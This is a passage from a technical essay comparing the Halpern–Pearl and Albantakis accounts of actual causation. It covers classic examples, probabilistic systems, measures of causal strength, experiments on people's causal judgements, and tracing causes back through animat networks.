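The methods agree about the loaded gun, where A loads a gun that B doesn't fire and C shoots the prisoner. They disagree about fires involving lightning and a match. When the fire needs both, the modified definition counts them as two separate causes, while the Albantakis account counts them as one joint cause. When either is enough, the modified definition gives the joint cause, while the Albantakis account gives a single event but doesn't determine which one.

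### The major and the sergeant

A major and a sergeant can each order a corporal to shoot, order him to halt, or stay silent. If their orders conflict, the corporal obeys the major. Here both order him to shoot, and he does. If M and S are 0 for silence, 1 for "shoot" and 2 for "halt", the corporal shoots when

(M = 1) ∨ (S = 1 ∧ M ≠ 2)

Under the modified definition, the major's order is a cause because he could have ordered the corporal to halt. The sergeant's order isn't, because the corporal would have obeyed the major whatever the sergeant did. The 2001 and 2005 definitions count both orders, since they let the analyst suppose the major was silent. In the Albantakis account, the major's order guarantees the shot and the sergeant's doesn't, so the major's is the only cause.

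Both verdicts depend on an order the major could have given but didn't. If he could only order the corporal to shoot or stay silent, either order would be enough, as in the case of the fire that needs only one source. The modified definition would then give the two orders as a joint cause, and the Albantakis account would leave the cause undetermined between them. This dependence on an order never given is reasonable if the mechanism includes the corporal's readiness to put the major first, because that readiness matters only when the orders conflict. But it means an analyst has to list all the options people had, with as much care as the ones they took.

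### The lamp and the ranch vote

The lamp comes on if at least two of its three switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1. Moving either B or C to 0 would put all three switches in different positions and turn the lamp off, so B's position and C's position are separate causes under the modified definition. A's position is not a cause. In the Albantakis account, no switch is a cause by itself, because fixing one switch in any position leaves the lamp on in 7 of the 9 states of the other two, the same proportion as when no switch is fixed.

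In the 2017 version of their paper, Albantakis and colleagues give the strength of B and C together as 1.95 bits. This appears to be a mistake. With nothing specified, the lamp is on with probability 21/27, or 7/9. Fixing B and C at −1 raises this to 1, so

α = log₂(9/7) = 0.363 bits

The larger figure seems to come from a wrong baseline. B and C are both at −1 with probability 1/7 if the lamp is on and 1/9 if the lamp's state is unknown, so the correct figure is log₂(9/7), or 0.363 bits. Using 1/27 instead of 1/9, which is the probability of one state of all three switches, gives log₂(27/7), or 1.95 bits. All three switches together are also listed at 0.363 bits in the same passage, where that set is excluded as weaker. With the correct figure the two sets tie, and the smaller set is preferred under the tie rule, so B and C are still the cause. The lamp does not appear in the body of the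 2019 journal version.

In the ranch vote, a₁ and a₂ vote for the round-up and the other three vote against. Under the modified definition, a₁'s vote is a cause because without it the majority would have kept everyone home. Changing only a₂'s vote would not have kept them home, because a₂ to a₅ would all have voted the opposite way from a₁, and the rule lets a₁ decide in that case. But changing both a₂'s vote and one of the three votes against would have kept them home. Halpern's 2015 paper listed only a₁'s vote as a cause, and he corrected this in a book the following year.

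The Albantakis verdict also changed. In 2017 the cause was a₁'s and a₂'s votes together. In the journal version, Albantakis and colleagues report a tie between that pair and a₁'s vote together with the three votes against. Those four votes also guarantee the round-up. If a₂ votes for it, a₁ and a₂ agree and their choice prevails, and if a₂ votes against it, a₁ decides. So neither method gives most people's intuitive answer, that only a₁ and a₂ caused the round-up.

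### Why the methods group causes differently

The pattern is simple to explain when the outcome is a single element without noise and the candidate causes are its direct inputs. A set of inputs is sufficient if their actual states guarantee the outcome whatever the other inputs do.

In the Albantakis account, the strength of a set x as a cause of the outcome y is then

α = log₂ [p(y | x) / p(y)]

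The probability p(y | x) can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only when x is sufficient. All sufficient sets therefore tie at log₂ [1/p(y)], and every other set is weaker. The tie rule removes any set that contains a smaller sufficient one, which leaves the minimally sufficient sets. The strengths in the table therefore depend only on how many input states give the outcome. For example, the corporal shoots in 4 of 9 states, so the strength is log₂(9/4) ≈ 1.17.

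Under the modified HP definition, changing a set of inputs can prevent the outcome only if the unchanged inputs are not sufficient for it. This holds exactly when the changed set includes at least one member of every minimally sufficient set. A cause is a set that meets this condition and contains no smaller set that does.

The ranch vote has two minimally sufficient sets, {a₁, a₂} and {a₁, a₃, a₄, a₅}. Changing a₁'s vote breaks up both sets, since a₁ belongs to each. If a₁'s vote stays the same, one has to change a₂'s vote to break up the first set and the vote of a₃, a₄ or a₅ to break up the second. This gives the four causes in the table.

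The same procedure works in reverse, so an analyst who has either complete list can derive the other. In these simple systems, the two methods therefore differ on which sets of inputs count as causes, but not on how the outcome depends on the inputs. They give the same result only when one input was sufficient by itself and no other set was minimally sufficient, as with C's shot and the major's order. But an analyst who reports just one of several tied causes loses the information needed to work out what would have prevented the outcome.

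### Whether the modified definition reverses the logic

Albantakis and colleagues object that the modified definition gets the two fires backwards, because it treats the events as separate causes when both were needed and as a joint cause when either was enough. Halpern says that distinguishing the two cases is arguably an advantage of the definition.

The objection looks stronger in a version of the loaded gun case where B fires too. Either the gun that A loaded and B fired or C's gun would now be enough to kill the prisoner. The modified definition gives two joint causes: A's loading together with C's shot, and B's shot together with C's shot. Neither pair matches a way of killing the prisoner, since C needed no help from A or B. The Albantakis account matches both ways, because it gives the cause as either A's loading together with B's shot, or C's shot alone.

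But the modified definition's pairs do describe how to save him, by stopping C and either the loading or the firing of the other gun. If an outcome needs two events, preventing either one prevents it, and if either event is enough, one has to prevent both. A test based on prevention should therefore turn "and" into "or". The objection succeeds only if a cause must have been enough to produce the outcome, which Halpern doesn't assume.

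Neither method fits ordinary speech very well, because most people would call both the lightning and the match causes in either version of the fire. When one source is enough to start the fire, calling each event part of a cause is closer to what people say than leaving the cause undetermined.

### Systems with chance

Most research on actual causation concerns deterministic systems, as *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) points out. The Albantakis account applies unchanged to systems with chance. In the earlier example, an element copies its input A correctly 90% of the time. When A is on, A = 1 is the cause of a correct output, with a strength of log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848 bits, and an error has no cause in the model.

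The modified HP definition depends on what would have happened with a different input, which the 90% figure doesn't determine. One solution is to include the chance in the context as noise. Each run is then deterministic, but the verdict depends on how the noise works. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* that Halpern computes probabilities of causation by averaging over this kind of noise.

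Suppose that two programs simulate the noisy element, each drawing a random number r between 0 and 1:

- The inverting program copies the input if r is below 0.9 and otherwise outputs the opposite.
- The threshold program turns the output on if r is below 0.9 when the input is on, or below 0.1 when it is off.

Both programs are right 90% of the time for either input. In a run where A is on and the output is off, r must be at least 0.9 in both. If the analyst reruns the inverting program with the same r but A off, the output comes on, so A being on was a but-for cause of the error. In the threshold program, the output stays off, so A being on was not a cause. No experiment that records only inputs and outputs could distinguish the two programs.

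*A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition of 'Actual Cause'* (Fenton-Glynn, 2016) changes the definition instead. It replaces the requirement that changing the cause would prevent the outcome with a requirement that, under some contingency, the outcome be more probable with the cause than without it, and remain so when the analyst returns intermediate variables to their actual values. For the noisy element, this gives the same verdicts as the Albantakis account.

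Because Fenton-Glynn builds on the earlier HP definitions, his version also counts the sergeant's order as a cause.

*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) uses equations that can allow several values without giving them probabilities. The basic test is whether changing the candidate cause might have changed the outcome. To handle preemption, the analyst may remove certain arrows from the model and treat the missing influence as chance. For example, if the analyst removes the arrow from Billy's hit to the bottle, the bottle might have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause.

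In one of Beckers's examples, a patient receives the usual treatment and doesn't recover, but might have recovered with another treatment that sometimes works. The noisy element has the same structure. The output might have come on if A had been off, so A = 1 counts as a cause of the error.

| Approach | Is A = 1 a cause of a correct output? | Is A = 1 a cause of an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Albantakis account | Yes (0.848 bits) | No |
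| Modified HP, inverting program | Yes | Yes |
| Modified HP, threshold program | Yes, in 8 of 9 such runs on average | No |
| Fenton-Glynn | Yes | No |
| Beckers (2025) | Yes | Yes |

Beckers's verdict on errors is hard to accept when the alternative would probably have been worse. If the usual treatment works nine times in ten and the alternative works one time in a thousand, giving the usual treatment still counts as a cause of the patient's failure to recover. Probabilities could help separate such cases. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2024) begins a probabilistic extension of the framework, but Beckers considers it far from finished and has left a probabilistic definition of actual causation to future work.

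If the analyst knows only that the element is right 90% of the time, it seems best to say that the error has no cause in the model. If the analyst knows the source of the noise, they can add it as another element. For the inverting program, this would be a flag that is on whenever the program inverts its input. The input and the flag are then separate causes of the error under the modified definition, and a joint cause with a strength of 1 bit under the Albantakis account. That figure gives both states of the flag equal weight, although the flag is on in only a tenth of runs.

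Noise causes a different problem when a signal passes through several elements. Suppose A feeds a relay, which feeds an output, and the relay and output each copy their input correctly 90% of the time. A is on, the relay wrongly stays off, and the output wrongly comes on. In a calculation over both steps at once, A = 1 raises the probability that the output is on from 0.5 to 0.82, which gives A = 1 a strength of 0.71 bits. But the signal from A never got past the relay. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a calculation over several steps ignores the states in between and can't yet handle incomplete processes like this one.

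Fenton-Glynn's definition gives a better answer here. With the relay held off, as it actually was, the output has a probability of 0.1, which is lower than the 0.18 it would have had with A off and the relay free to vary. A = 1 is therefore not a cause.

### Choosing a method for the question

The modified HP definition is better for finding out what would have prevented an outcome. The analyst should list every cause and say which change would have worked. In the case of the major, an order to halt would have prevented the shot, but silence would not. When chance matters, Fenton-Glynn's version can serve the same purpose. *Robot pouring* describes a practical use in which researchers estimated the probabilities with neural networks, identified why a robot had spilled while pouring, and used the results to choose settings that would avoid a spill.

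To find what secured an outcome, the analyst can use the Albantakis account and report all the tied causes. The lamp, for example, will stay on if B and C stay where they are, wherever someone moves A. If the system is noisy or the outcome involves several elements, the cause may not guarantee the outcome, so the analyst should also report how probable the outcome is given the cause.

The effects in the Albantakis account better show what each part contributed. In the ranch vote, a₁'s vote raises the probability of the round-up from 1/2 to 13/16, or by 0.70 bits, and a₂'s raises it to 11/16, or by 0.46 bits. Each of the three votes against lowers it to 7/16 and so has no effect by itself, although all three belong to one of the tied causes. As with the loaded gun that nobody fired, these averages don't show whether a vote mattered in the actual case.

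Neither method can make up for a step missing from the model. Urbaniak and colleagues imagine a bank that rejects all women and checks the credit scores of men only, so it lends only to men with good credit. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is rejected. She meets neither condition. If the model's only inputs are gender and credit, the modified definition gives her gender and credit as a joint cause, and the Albantakis account leaves the cause undetermined between them. But the bank never checked her credit. If the analyst adds a variable for whether the applicant failed a credit check, the modified definition gives her gender as the only cause of the rejection. The Albantakis account gives the same answer for the bank's final decision, which depends directly on gender and the result of the check.

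## Measuring how strong a cause is

In the Albantakis account, every cause and effect has a strength measured in bits. Psychologists, philosophers and information theorists have proposed many other measures, which can rank the same causes differently. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) points out that the causal model already determines what any intervention would do. A strength figure only summarizes the model, so an analyst has to choose which feature of it to measure.

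### What the number could mean

Suppose a gate has two inputs, A and B, and that both inputs and the output are on (1). Let p be the probability that the output is on when neither input is specified, p₁ the probability when A is set to 1, and p₀ the probability when A is set to 0. If every input state has equal weight, an AND gate has p = ¼, p₁ = ½ and p₀ = 0, and an OR gate has p = ¾, p₁ = 1 and p₀ = ½. The table gives the strength of A = 1 on six measures.

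| Meaning of the measure | Formula | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the outcome's probability | p₁ − p | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between presence and absence of the cause | p₁ − p₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Power to produce an outcome that would otherwise be absent | (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Necessity on this occasion | 1 if A ← 0 turns the output off while B stays on, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
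| Sufficiency | p₁ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Information | log₂(p₁ / p) | 1 bit | 0.415 bits |

The two simplest measures give the same result for both gates, but necessity and sufficiency rank the gates in opposite orders. A was necessary for the AND gate's output but would have been enough for it only half the time, whereas A was enough for the OR gate's output but not necessary. Whether A is a stronger cause in one gate than in the other therefore depends on the measure chosen.

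*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reviews several of these measures. The psychologist Cheng proposed the "power" measure for causes that work separately, as in an OR gate. Pearl proposed the probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient. In these gates, Pearl's measure equals p₁ − p₀, because A determines the output only when B is on (AND) or off (OR), and B is in each state half the time.

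The information measure depends on the ratio between probabilities rather than the difference. A cause that raises the outcome's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 has a strength of 1 bit, and so does one that raises it from 0.5 to 1. This makes the measure useful for explaining rare events, but a cause can have a strength of many bits even if the outcome remained very unlikely.

### Weighting the alternatives that did not happen

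Every measure in the table except necessity depends on how much weight the analyst gives to input states that did not occur. Suppose that A is on 90% of the time and B is on 10% of the time, independently of each other, and that both happen to be on now. The information measure gives these strengths in bits:

| Weights | A = 1, AND gate | B = 1, AND gate | A = 1, OR gate | B = 1, OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
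| Equal | 1 | 1 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| Observed frequencies | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With observed frequencies, the AND gate's output is on 9% of the time. Specifying that A is on raises this only to 10%, while specifying that B is on raises it to 90%.

Albantakis and colleagues use equal weights because observed frequencies depend on the system's other mechanisms and its starting state. Moving the AND gate to a circuit where B is usually on would change the strengths in the bottom row, even though the gate would respond to its inputs as before.

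Weighting alternatives by frequency makes sense because some hardly ever happen. A forest fire that needs both oxygen and lightning works like an AND gate. With equal weights, a forest without oxygen counts as much as one with it, so the oxygen and the lightning have the same strength. This doesn't help explain why forests burn on some days and not on others. Equal weights also work poorly for an image classifier, because nearly all possible combinations of pixel values look like random noise, and the strengths would mostly reflect how the classifier treats noise.

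Ay and Polani's measure of information flow can use either kind of weight. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) gives the formula, in which p(x) is the weight of each value of the cause:

I(X → Y) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_y p(y | do(x)) × log₂ [p(y | do(x)) / Σ_x′ p(x′) p(y | do(x′))]

To calculate the information flow from X to Y, the analyst sets X to each of its values in turn, compares the resulting probabilities for Y with their average, and averages the log ratios. With equal weights, the flow from A to the output is 0.31 bits for both the AND gate and the OR gate. The average covers cases where A is off as well as on, so it describes A's general influence rather than what A = 1 did on this occasion. *Direct and Indirect Effects* notes that it is hard to state a concise causal question that information flow answers.

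For the equality gate, the flow from A is zero if B is unspecified. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) explains that to isolate a direct effect, the analyst must also set the outcome's other direct causes. If the analyst sets B too, the flow from A is 1 bit.

In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing and colleagues measure the strength of an arrow in the causal model by cutting it. They replace the signal along the arrow with random values that have the same frequencies as the source but are independent of it. The strength is the relative entropy between the system's probability distributions before and after the cut, which measures how far apart they are. If A is on 90% of the time and B 10%, the arrow from A to an OR gate has a strength of 0.42 bits and the arrow from B has 0.05. B is usually off, so the output usually depends on A. These strengths describe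 the gate's normal operation sensibly, but they are misleading about an occasion when both inputs were on and either was enough. Albantakis and colleagues similarly accept that observed frequencies make sense for *expected* strength but not for actual causation.

An analyst who can only observe a system can still put a lower limit on the strength of an arrow. *Inferring latent structures via information inequalities* (2014) sets this limit at the information that the cause and the outcome share once the outcome's other direct causes are known. The limit can be far too low. Suppose one switch turns both inputs of an AND gate, A and B, on half the time and off half the time. Once B is known, A adds no information about the output, so the limit is zero, but cutting the arrow from A gives a strength of half a bit.

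Arrow strength can also give a relay credit for information it merely passes on. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that an arrow's strength is the same whether its source generated the information or inherited it. The paper proposes a separate measure of what each variable adds itself. An engineer needs arrow strength to find the wire that carries a signal, and the second measure to find where the signal originated.

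*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) raises a broader doubt about whether measures based on interventions describe how information flows in an undisturbed system. This is a minor concern for a logic circuit, because setting a gate's input doesn't change how the gate works. It is more serious for living tissue, where forcing a neuron to fire might change how its neighbours respond.

For a single transition in a known circuit, equal weights seem the better default, because unrelated parts of the system shouldn't affect the answer. But equal weights aren't neutral, because splitting one state into two changes the result. Frequencies are better for questions about how a system normally behaves. The analyst should report the weights along with the strength, because they can change it from 1 bit to 0.15 or 3.32, as the table above shows.

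### A majority gate with one input fixed

The choice of background conditions can change a strength just as much. Consider again the majority gate that fires when at least three of its four inputs are on, with A, B and C on and D off. It fires in 5 of 16 input states when D is free to vary, so the strength of its cause, ABC = 111, is

α = log₂(16/5) = log₂(3.2) = 1.68 bits

Albantakis and colleagues then suppose that the gate represents a vote and that D always votes no. They make D = 0 a background condition, which leaves eight input states, and the gate fires in only one of them. The strength becomes

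α = log₂(8) = 3 bits

The causal links are the same in both models, but all of them are stronger in the second.

| Occurrence | Strength when D can vary (bits) | Strength when D = 0 is fixed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Each single active input, effect | 0.68 | 1 |
| Each pair of active inputs, effect | 0.58 | 1 |
| All three active inputs, effect | 0.42 | 1 |
| All three active inputs, cause | 1.68 | 3 |

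Albantakis and colleagues say the higher figures capture the intuition that the yes votes matter more if D is certain to vote no.

Fixing an input can also lower the strength. If all four inputs are on and D can vary, the cause is any three of them, with a strength of 1.68 bits. If D is instead fixed at 1 as a background condition, any two of the other three are enough. The gate then fires in four of eight states, so the strength falls to 1 bit.

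The strength of ABC = 111 is 1.68 bits in one model and 3 bits in the other, although the device and the event are the same. Neither figure is the true strength, because each depends on what its model leaves open. Strengths from two models are therefore comparable only if the models have the same background conditions, possible states and weights. Giving the probabilities as well makes the difference easy to see. The cause raised the chance of firing from 5/16 to 1 in the first model and from 1/8 to 1 in the second.

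### Experiments on people's graded judgements

Psychologists have tested whether strength measures match people's judgements. Icard and colleagues propose that people imagine alternatives to what happened, and more often imagine normal ones. When they imagine the cause absent, they check whether it was necessary, and when they imagine it present, they check whether it was sufficient:

strength = p(A = 0) × necessity + p(A = 1) × sufficiency

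p(A = 1) represents how normal A is, which can depend on frequency or on rules. When both inputs are on, the strength of A is 1 − p(A = 1) × p(B = 0) for an AND gate and p(A = 1) for an OR gate. Making A less normal should therefore make it seem a stronger cause in an AND gate and a weaker one in an OR gate.

Earlier experiments had found the effect for AND gates. In one story, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving her none to take a message with. People were more inclined to say that the professor caused the problem if only assistants were allowed to take pens. As far as Icard and colleagues knew, nobody had considered the opposite effect for OR gates.

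Two experiments each recruited 480 people online, of whom 426 and 370 passed the comprehension checks and were included in the analysis. Each person read one version of one of four stories. In the first experiment, Billy either followed or broke a rule, and the outcome required either both Billy and Suzy or just one of them. For example, a motion detector went off if it detected at least one person in some versions, and only if it detected two in others. The second experiment used unlikely events instead of broken rules. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the event caused the outcome.

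| Kind of norm | What the outcome needed | Mean rating, normal event | Mean rating, abnormal event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Both events | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Rules | Either event | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Frequency | Both events | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Frequency | Either event | 4.67 | 3.89 |

The ratings moved in the predicted direction in all four rows. The result for OR gates is hard to explain as blame, because people rated Billy as less of a cause when he broke a rule. But when both events were needed, rule-breaking had a smaller effect in the one story with a good outcome, so Icard and colleagues allow that other processes may also be involved. Kirfel and Lagnado tested the same measure in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition* while controlling for what the people in the stories knew, a factor they say researchers often neglect.

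Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, instead propose that people imagine many ways the situation could have gone and judge a cause by how closely it correlates with the outcome across them. In their model, each input keeps its actual value with probability *s* and otherwise takes a random value according to its normal odds. Their data were best fitted by *s* = 0.73. With this value, if A and B are both on and would normally each be on half the time, the correlation between A and the output is 0.68 for an AND gate and 0.34 for an OR gate.

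To compare the two theories, Quillien and Lucas used a majority-gate game in which a player draws one ball from each of four urns and wins with at least three coloured balls. Two urns had one coloured ball in ten and the others had nine in ten. The player drew a coloured ball from all four, so no single draw was necessary for the win. In this case, Icard's measure predicts higher causal ratings for the likely draws, while the correlation model predicts higher ones for the unlikely draws. The 37 participants gave the unlikely draws a mean rating of 6.45 out of 9 and the likely draws 5.35.

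Another game had three urns, in which 1, 10 and 19 of the 20 balls were coloured, and the player needed two coloured balls to win. When all three balls drawn were coloured, people rated the even-odds draw highest as a cause of the win (6.52, against 5.52 for the unlikely draw and 5.12 for the likely one). When the ball from the likely urn was black instead, they rated the unlikely draw highest (7.65, against 6.36 for the even-odds draw). The correlation model predicted both results. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the five average ratings, compared with 0.67 for Icard's measure.

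Icard's measure did better in a game that required balls of two different colours, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.80. In a final study, 357 people watched videos of a pinball-like game in which a flipper sent the ball to one side, where it landed in a winning bucket. The ball never reached a second flipper on the other side, whose position determined whether the ball would have won there too. People rated the first flipper's direction as more of a cause if the ball would have missed the bucket on the other side (7.11) than if it would have landed in it (4.95).

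The correlation model fits average ratings better than individual ones. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, taught 47 students how four hormones affect one another in mice and asked each for 56 judgements. The two best models, both versions of the correlation model, had correlations of about 0.95 with the students' average ratings of causes. When the researchers calculated the correlation for each student separately, the average was only 0.73. Students also varied widely in how much weight they gave to the actual state. The median weight was 0.26, well below the 0.73 in Quillien and Lucas's studies, and a model that ignored the actual state best described about a fifth of the students.

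These two models fitted the ratings almost equally well even though they assume different mental processes, so we can't tell from the ratings which process people use. Icard and colleagues also did not directly test whether people sample alternatives in the proposed way.

The experiments can show which cause people are likely to name and how they may understand an explanation that names one, but not that one cause did more than another in the mechanism. In the four-urn game, for example, any three coloured balls win, so swapping two urns' results never changes the outcome. With equal weights, each coloured ball has an effect of 0.68 bits. With the game's real odds, an unlikely draw has an effect of 2.41 bits and a likely one 0.14 bits, which matches the order of people's ratings. But that match is evidence about how people weight alternatives, not about how an engineer should. The match also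 fails for OR gates, where the information measure with real odds gives both inputs the same strength but people favour the more normal one.

### Mistakes in using strength figures

Overlapping strengths should not be added as if they were separate contributions. In the majority gate with D free to vary, the effects of the three active inputs, their three pairs and the whole trio add up to 4.20 bits, although the cause's strength is only 1.68 bits. Adding the inputs one at a time does give the right total. A contributes 0.68 bits, B adds 0.58, and C adds the last 0.42.

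Causal strengths are also hard to compare between variables with different numbers of states. If one device copies the position of an on-off switch and another copies a dial with eight positions, the switch has a strength of 1 bit and the dial has a strength of 3 bits, although each completely determines its device's output. Dividing each strength by its largest possible value gives both a score of 1.

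Adding an option that nobody chose can also increase a cause's measured strength. In an example from Albantakis and colleagues, five of seven voters choose the first candidate and two choose the second. Any four of the five winning votes are the cause of the victory. With only two candidates, the strength of those four votes is 1 bit. With a third candidate who gets no votes, it is 1.89 bits, because the first candidate now wins in 27% of the possible combinations of votes instead of 50%. The increase doesn't mean that the winner's supporters did more, since nobody voted differently.

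Causal strength also doesn't measure blame. If the professor and the assistant each take a pen, and the receptionist runs out only because both did, each action has an effect of 1 bit whether or not the professor was allowed to take one. People's causal ratings don't measure blame either, since people rated Billy as less of a cause when he broke a rule and either person alone could have set off the detector. Judging blame requires facts that the causal model leaves out, such as what each person knew and which rules applied to them.

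## Tracing causes back over many time steps

A causal account covers a single update, so it traces an action only to the state immediately before it. A motor neuron in the spinal cord may directly cause a movement, but, as *A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari et al., 2020) points out, we usually want to know which events in the cortex or which stimulus triggered it. It is easy to trace further back by finding the causes of the action, then the causes of those causes, and so on, but the events found this way are not necessarily all causes of the action.

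### The backtracking procedure

Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) describe such a procedure in *When is an action caused from within?* They use it on simulated agents, called animats, which evolve to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. An animat has up to two sensors (S1 and S2), four hidden elements (A to D) and two motors (M1 and M2). All of them are on-off and free of noise. To trace an action, the analyst takes these steps:

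1. Find the actual cause of each motor's state and of the two motors' joint state, using the Albantakis method.
2. Pool all the elements that appear in these causes, in their actual states.
3. Treat the pooled state as the next thing to explain, and find the causes of every occurrence in it one step earlier.
4. Repeat until the causes contain only sensors, or until the trace has gone back fifteen steps.

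In one example, the animat moves right at time 15, which means that M1 is off and M2 is on.

| Occurrence at time 15 | Actual cause at time 14 | Strength (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| M1 = 0 | S2 = 1 with D = 1 | 1.415 |
| M2 = 1 | S2 = 1 with B = 0 and C = 0 | 0.415 |
| M1 = 0 with M2 = 1 | S2 = 1 with B = 0 and C = 0 | 0.415 |

Because the animat has no noise, the first two strengths show how common each motor state is. M1 is off after three-eighths of the possible input states, since log₂(8/3) = 1.415, and M2 is on after three-quarters of them. In the last row, the joint motor state carries 0.415 bits about S2, B and C that the separate motor states don't. B and C contribute by being off. S1 connects to both motors but is not part of any cause here, although it is part of one when the animat makes the same move at time 32.

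Pooling these causes gives (S2, B, C, D) = (1, 0, 0, 1). Juel and colleagues print the pooled state as (0, 1, 0, 1), which looks like a misprint because it contradicts their own list of causes. Anyone who used the printed state would next look for the causes of two events that never happened, S2 being off and B being on.

Four elements form fifteen occurrences. The environment sets the sensors, so S2 has no cause inside the network, and an occurrence that includes S2 has no joint cause either. Only the seven occurrences formed from B, C and D alone can have causes at time 13, and those causes form the next pool.

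To show how much each element matters, Juel and colleagues divide the strength of each cause equally among its elements. At time 14, S2 gets half of the 1.415-bit cause and a third of each 0.415-bit cause, or 0.98 bits in total. D gets 0.71 bits, and B and C get 0.28 each. The equal division is only a convention, because S2 and D together guaranteed that M1 would be off, and nothing in the mechanism makes each responsible for half.

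Pooling also loses information about which elements caused which states. D was part of the cause of M1's state only, and B was not part of that cause, but the next step also looks for a cause of B and D's joint state. Causes can also be tied. In the 2020 animat, one motor's cause was either {S1, A, C} or {S1, B, C}. Pooling both sets includes an element that the explanation doesn't need, while choosing one set is arbitrary and affects the results for every earlier time step.

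### Dependence across several steps

One alternative is to skip the intermediate steps. Albantakis and colleagues note that their formulas also work with the probability of the current state given the state *k* steps earlier. The analyst sets part of the earlier state, lets the system run for *k* steps, and averages over the rest as usual. This method finds what the outcome depends on but ignores what actually happened in between.

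The inverter circuit from the first section shows the problem. Suppose that A feeds both a relay, R, and an inverter, N, which in turn feed an OR gate, C:

R = A, N = ¬A, C = R ∨ N

A is on at time 0, so R is on and N is off at time 1, and C is on at time 2. A calculation across both steps gives A no influence, because C comes on whatever A does. Backtracking one step at a time does find A, because the cause of C = 1 is R = 1 (0.415 bits) and the cause of R = 1 is A = 1 (1 bit).

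Applying the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to the whole unrolled network also identifies A = 1 as a cause. When the analyst holds N at its actual value of 0 and turns A off, C turns off. Unlike backtracking, this tests the early event directly against the final outcome. But it takes much more work, because an eight-element animat followed over fifteen updates has 128 variables, and the analyst may have to try holding many combinations of them fixed.

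With noise, skipping steps can lead to the opposite mistake. In the earlier noisy relay example, skipping steps gave A a strength of 0.71 bits, although A's signal never got past the relay. Backtracking finds no cause of the output one step back, because the relay being off made the output less likely to come on, so the trace ends there without reaching A.

But backtracking can make a distant cause look more powerful than it is. For example, ten noisy elements might follow A in a row, each copying the one before it correctly 90% of the time. If A is on and every copy happens to be correct, the trace shows ten links of 0.85 bits each. Across all ten steps, however, A being on raises the probability that the last element is on only from 50% to about 55%, or by 0.15 bits. The trace accurately records the signal's route on this occasion, but the smaller number better indicates how well someone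 could control the last element by setting A.

### Why a cause of a cause may not be a cause

Causation is transitive if, whenever A causes B and B causes C, A also causes C. In the boulder example from the first section, the boulder makes the hiker duck and ducking saves him, but few people would say the boulder saved him. Beckers and Vennekens, in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, model the example with two equations:

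Duck = Boulder

Dies = Boulder ∧ ¬Duck

The hiker's survival depends on his ducking, and his ducking depends on the boulder. But his survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because if it hadn't fallen, he would have survived without ducking. The boulder isn't a cause of his survival under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition either, since with his ducking held fixed, he survives whether or not the boulder falls.

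*The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) uses routes to explain how this differs from preemption. A route from one event to another is active if changing the first would change the second while everything on the other routes is held at its actual value. If a trainee assassin shoots while a supervisor waits as a backup, the route from the trainee's shot to the death is active, because the victim would have lived if the trainee had not shot and the supervisor still had not. The boulder has no active route to the hiker's survival.

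Unrolling the network undoes this result. If each step takes one update, the boulder's fall at time 0 cannot act directly on the hiker at time 2. The model needs another variable, Near, for whether the boulder is about to reach him at time 1:

Duck = Boulder, Near = Boulder, Survives = Duck ∨ ¬Near

The analyst can now hold Near at 1 and remove the fall. The hiker then doesn't duck, but a boulder still arrives and kills him, so the fall becomes a cause of his survival under the modified definition. Near only lengthens an existing path, which makes this a counterexample to Halpern and Hitchcock's intuition that new variables matter only if they change the paths.

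The equations alone can't solve this, because the unrolled boulder model has the same structure as the inverter circuit. Ducking corresponds to the relay, and the path being clear (¬Near) to the inverter. Any test that uses only the equations and the actual states must therefore produce the same result for both cases, but most people say that A is a cause in the circuit and that the boulder is not a cause.

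A third example, from the philosopher Michael McDermott, has no second path. A right-handed terrorist is about to press a detonator when a dog bites his right hand, so he presses it with his left and the bomb explodes. Let P be 0 if he doesn't press the detonator, 1 if he uses his right hand and 2 if he uses his left. The bite caused P to be 2, and P = 2 caused the explosion, but the bite made no difference to whether the bomb went off.

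| Candidate cause | Usual judgement | Does backtracking reach it? | Dependence across both steps | Modified HP, unrolled network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 in the inverter circuit | Cause | Yes | None | Cause |
| The boulder's fall | Not a cause | Yes | None | Cause |
| The dog bite | Not a cause | Yes | None | Not a cause |

Even the last result depends on the choice of variables. Beckers and Vennekens use separate on-off variables for the two hands, which again gives the example the same structure as the inverter circuit. The bite is then a cause under the modified definition.

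We need something besides the equations to separate these cases. Hitchcock says that a model should not include variables for possibilities we consider too remote, and a boulder that arrives without having fallen seems to be one. The corresponding state in a circuit isn't remote, because an engineer can force a relay on, so it is reasonable to count A = 1 as a cause there.

Beckers and Vennekens propose a different rule. If the last event in a chain depends on the middle one and the middle one depends on the first, the first causes the last only if the last also depends on the first by the ordinary but-for test. This rule correctly excludes the boulder as a cause, with or without the extra variable. But it also excludes A = 1 once the inverter circuit has a relay, so it isn't a safe rule for finding where a signal came from.

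### When causation passes along a chain

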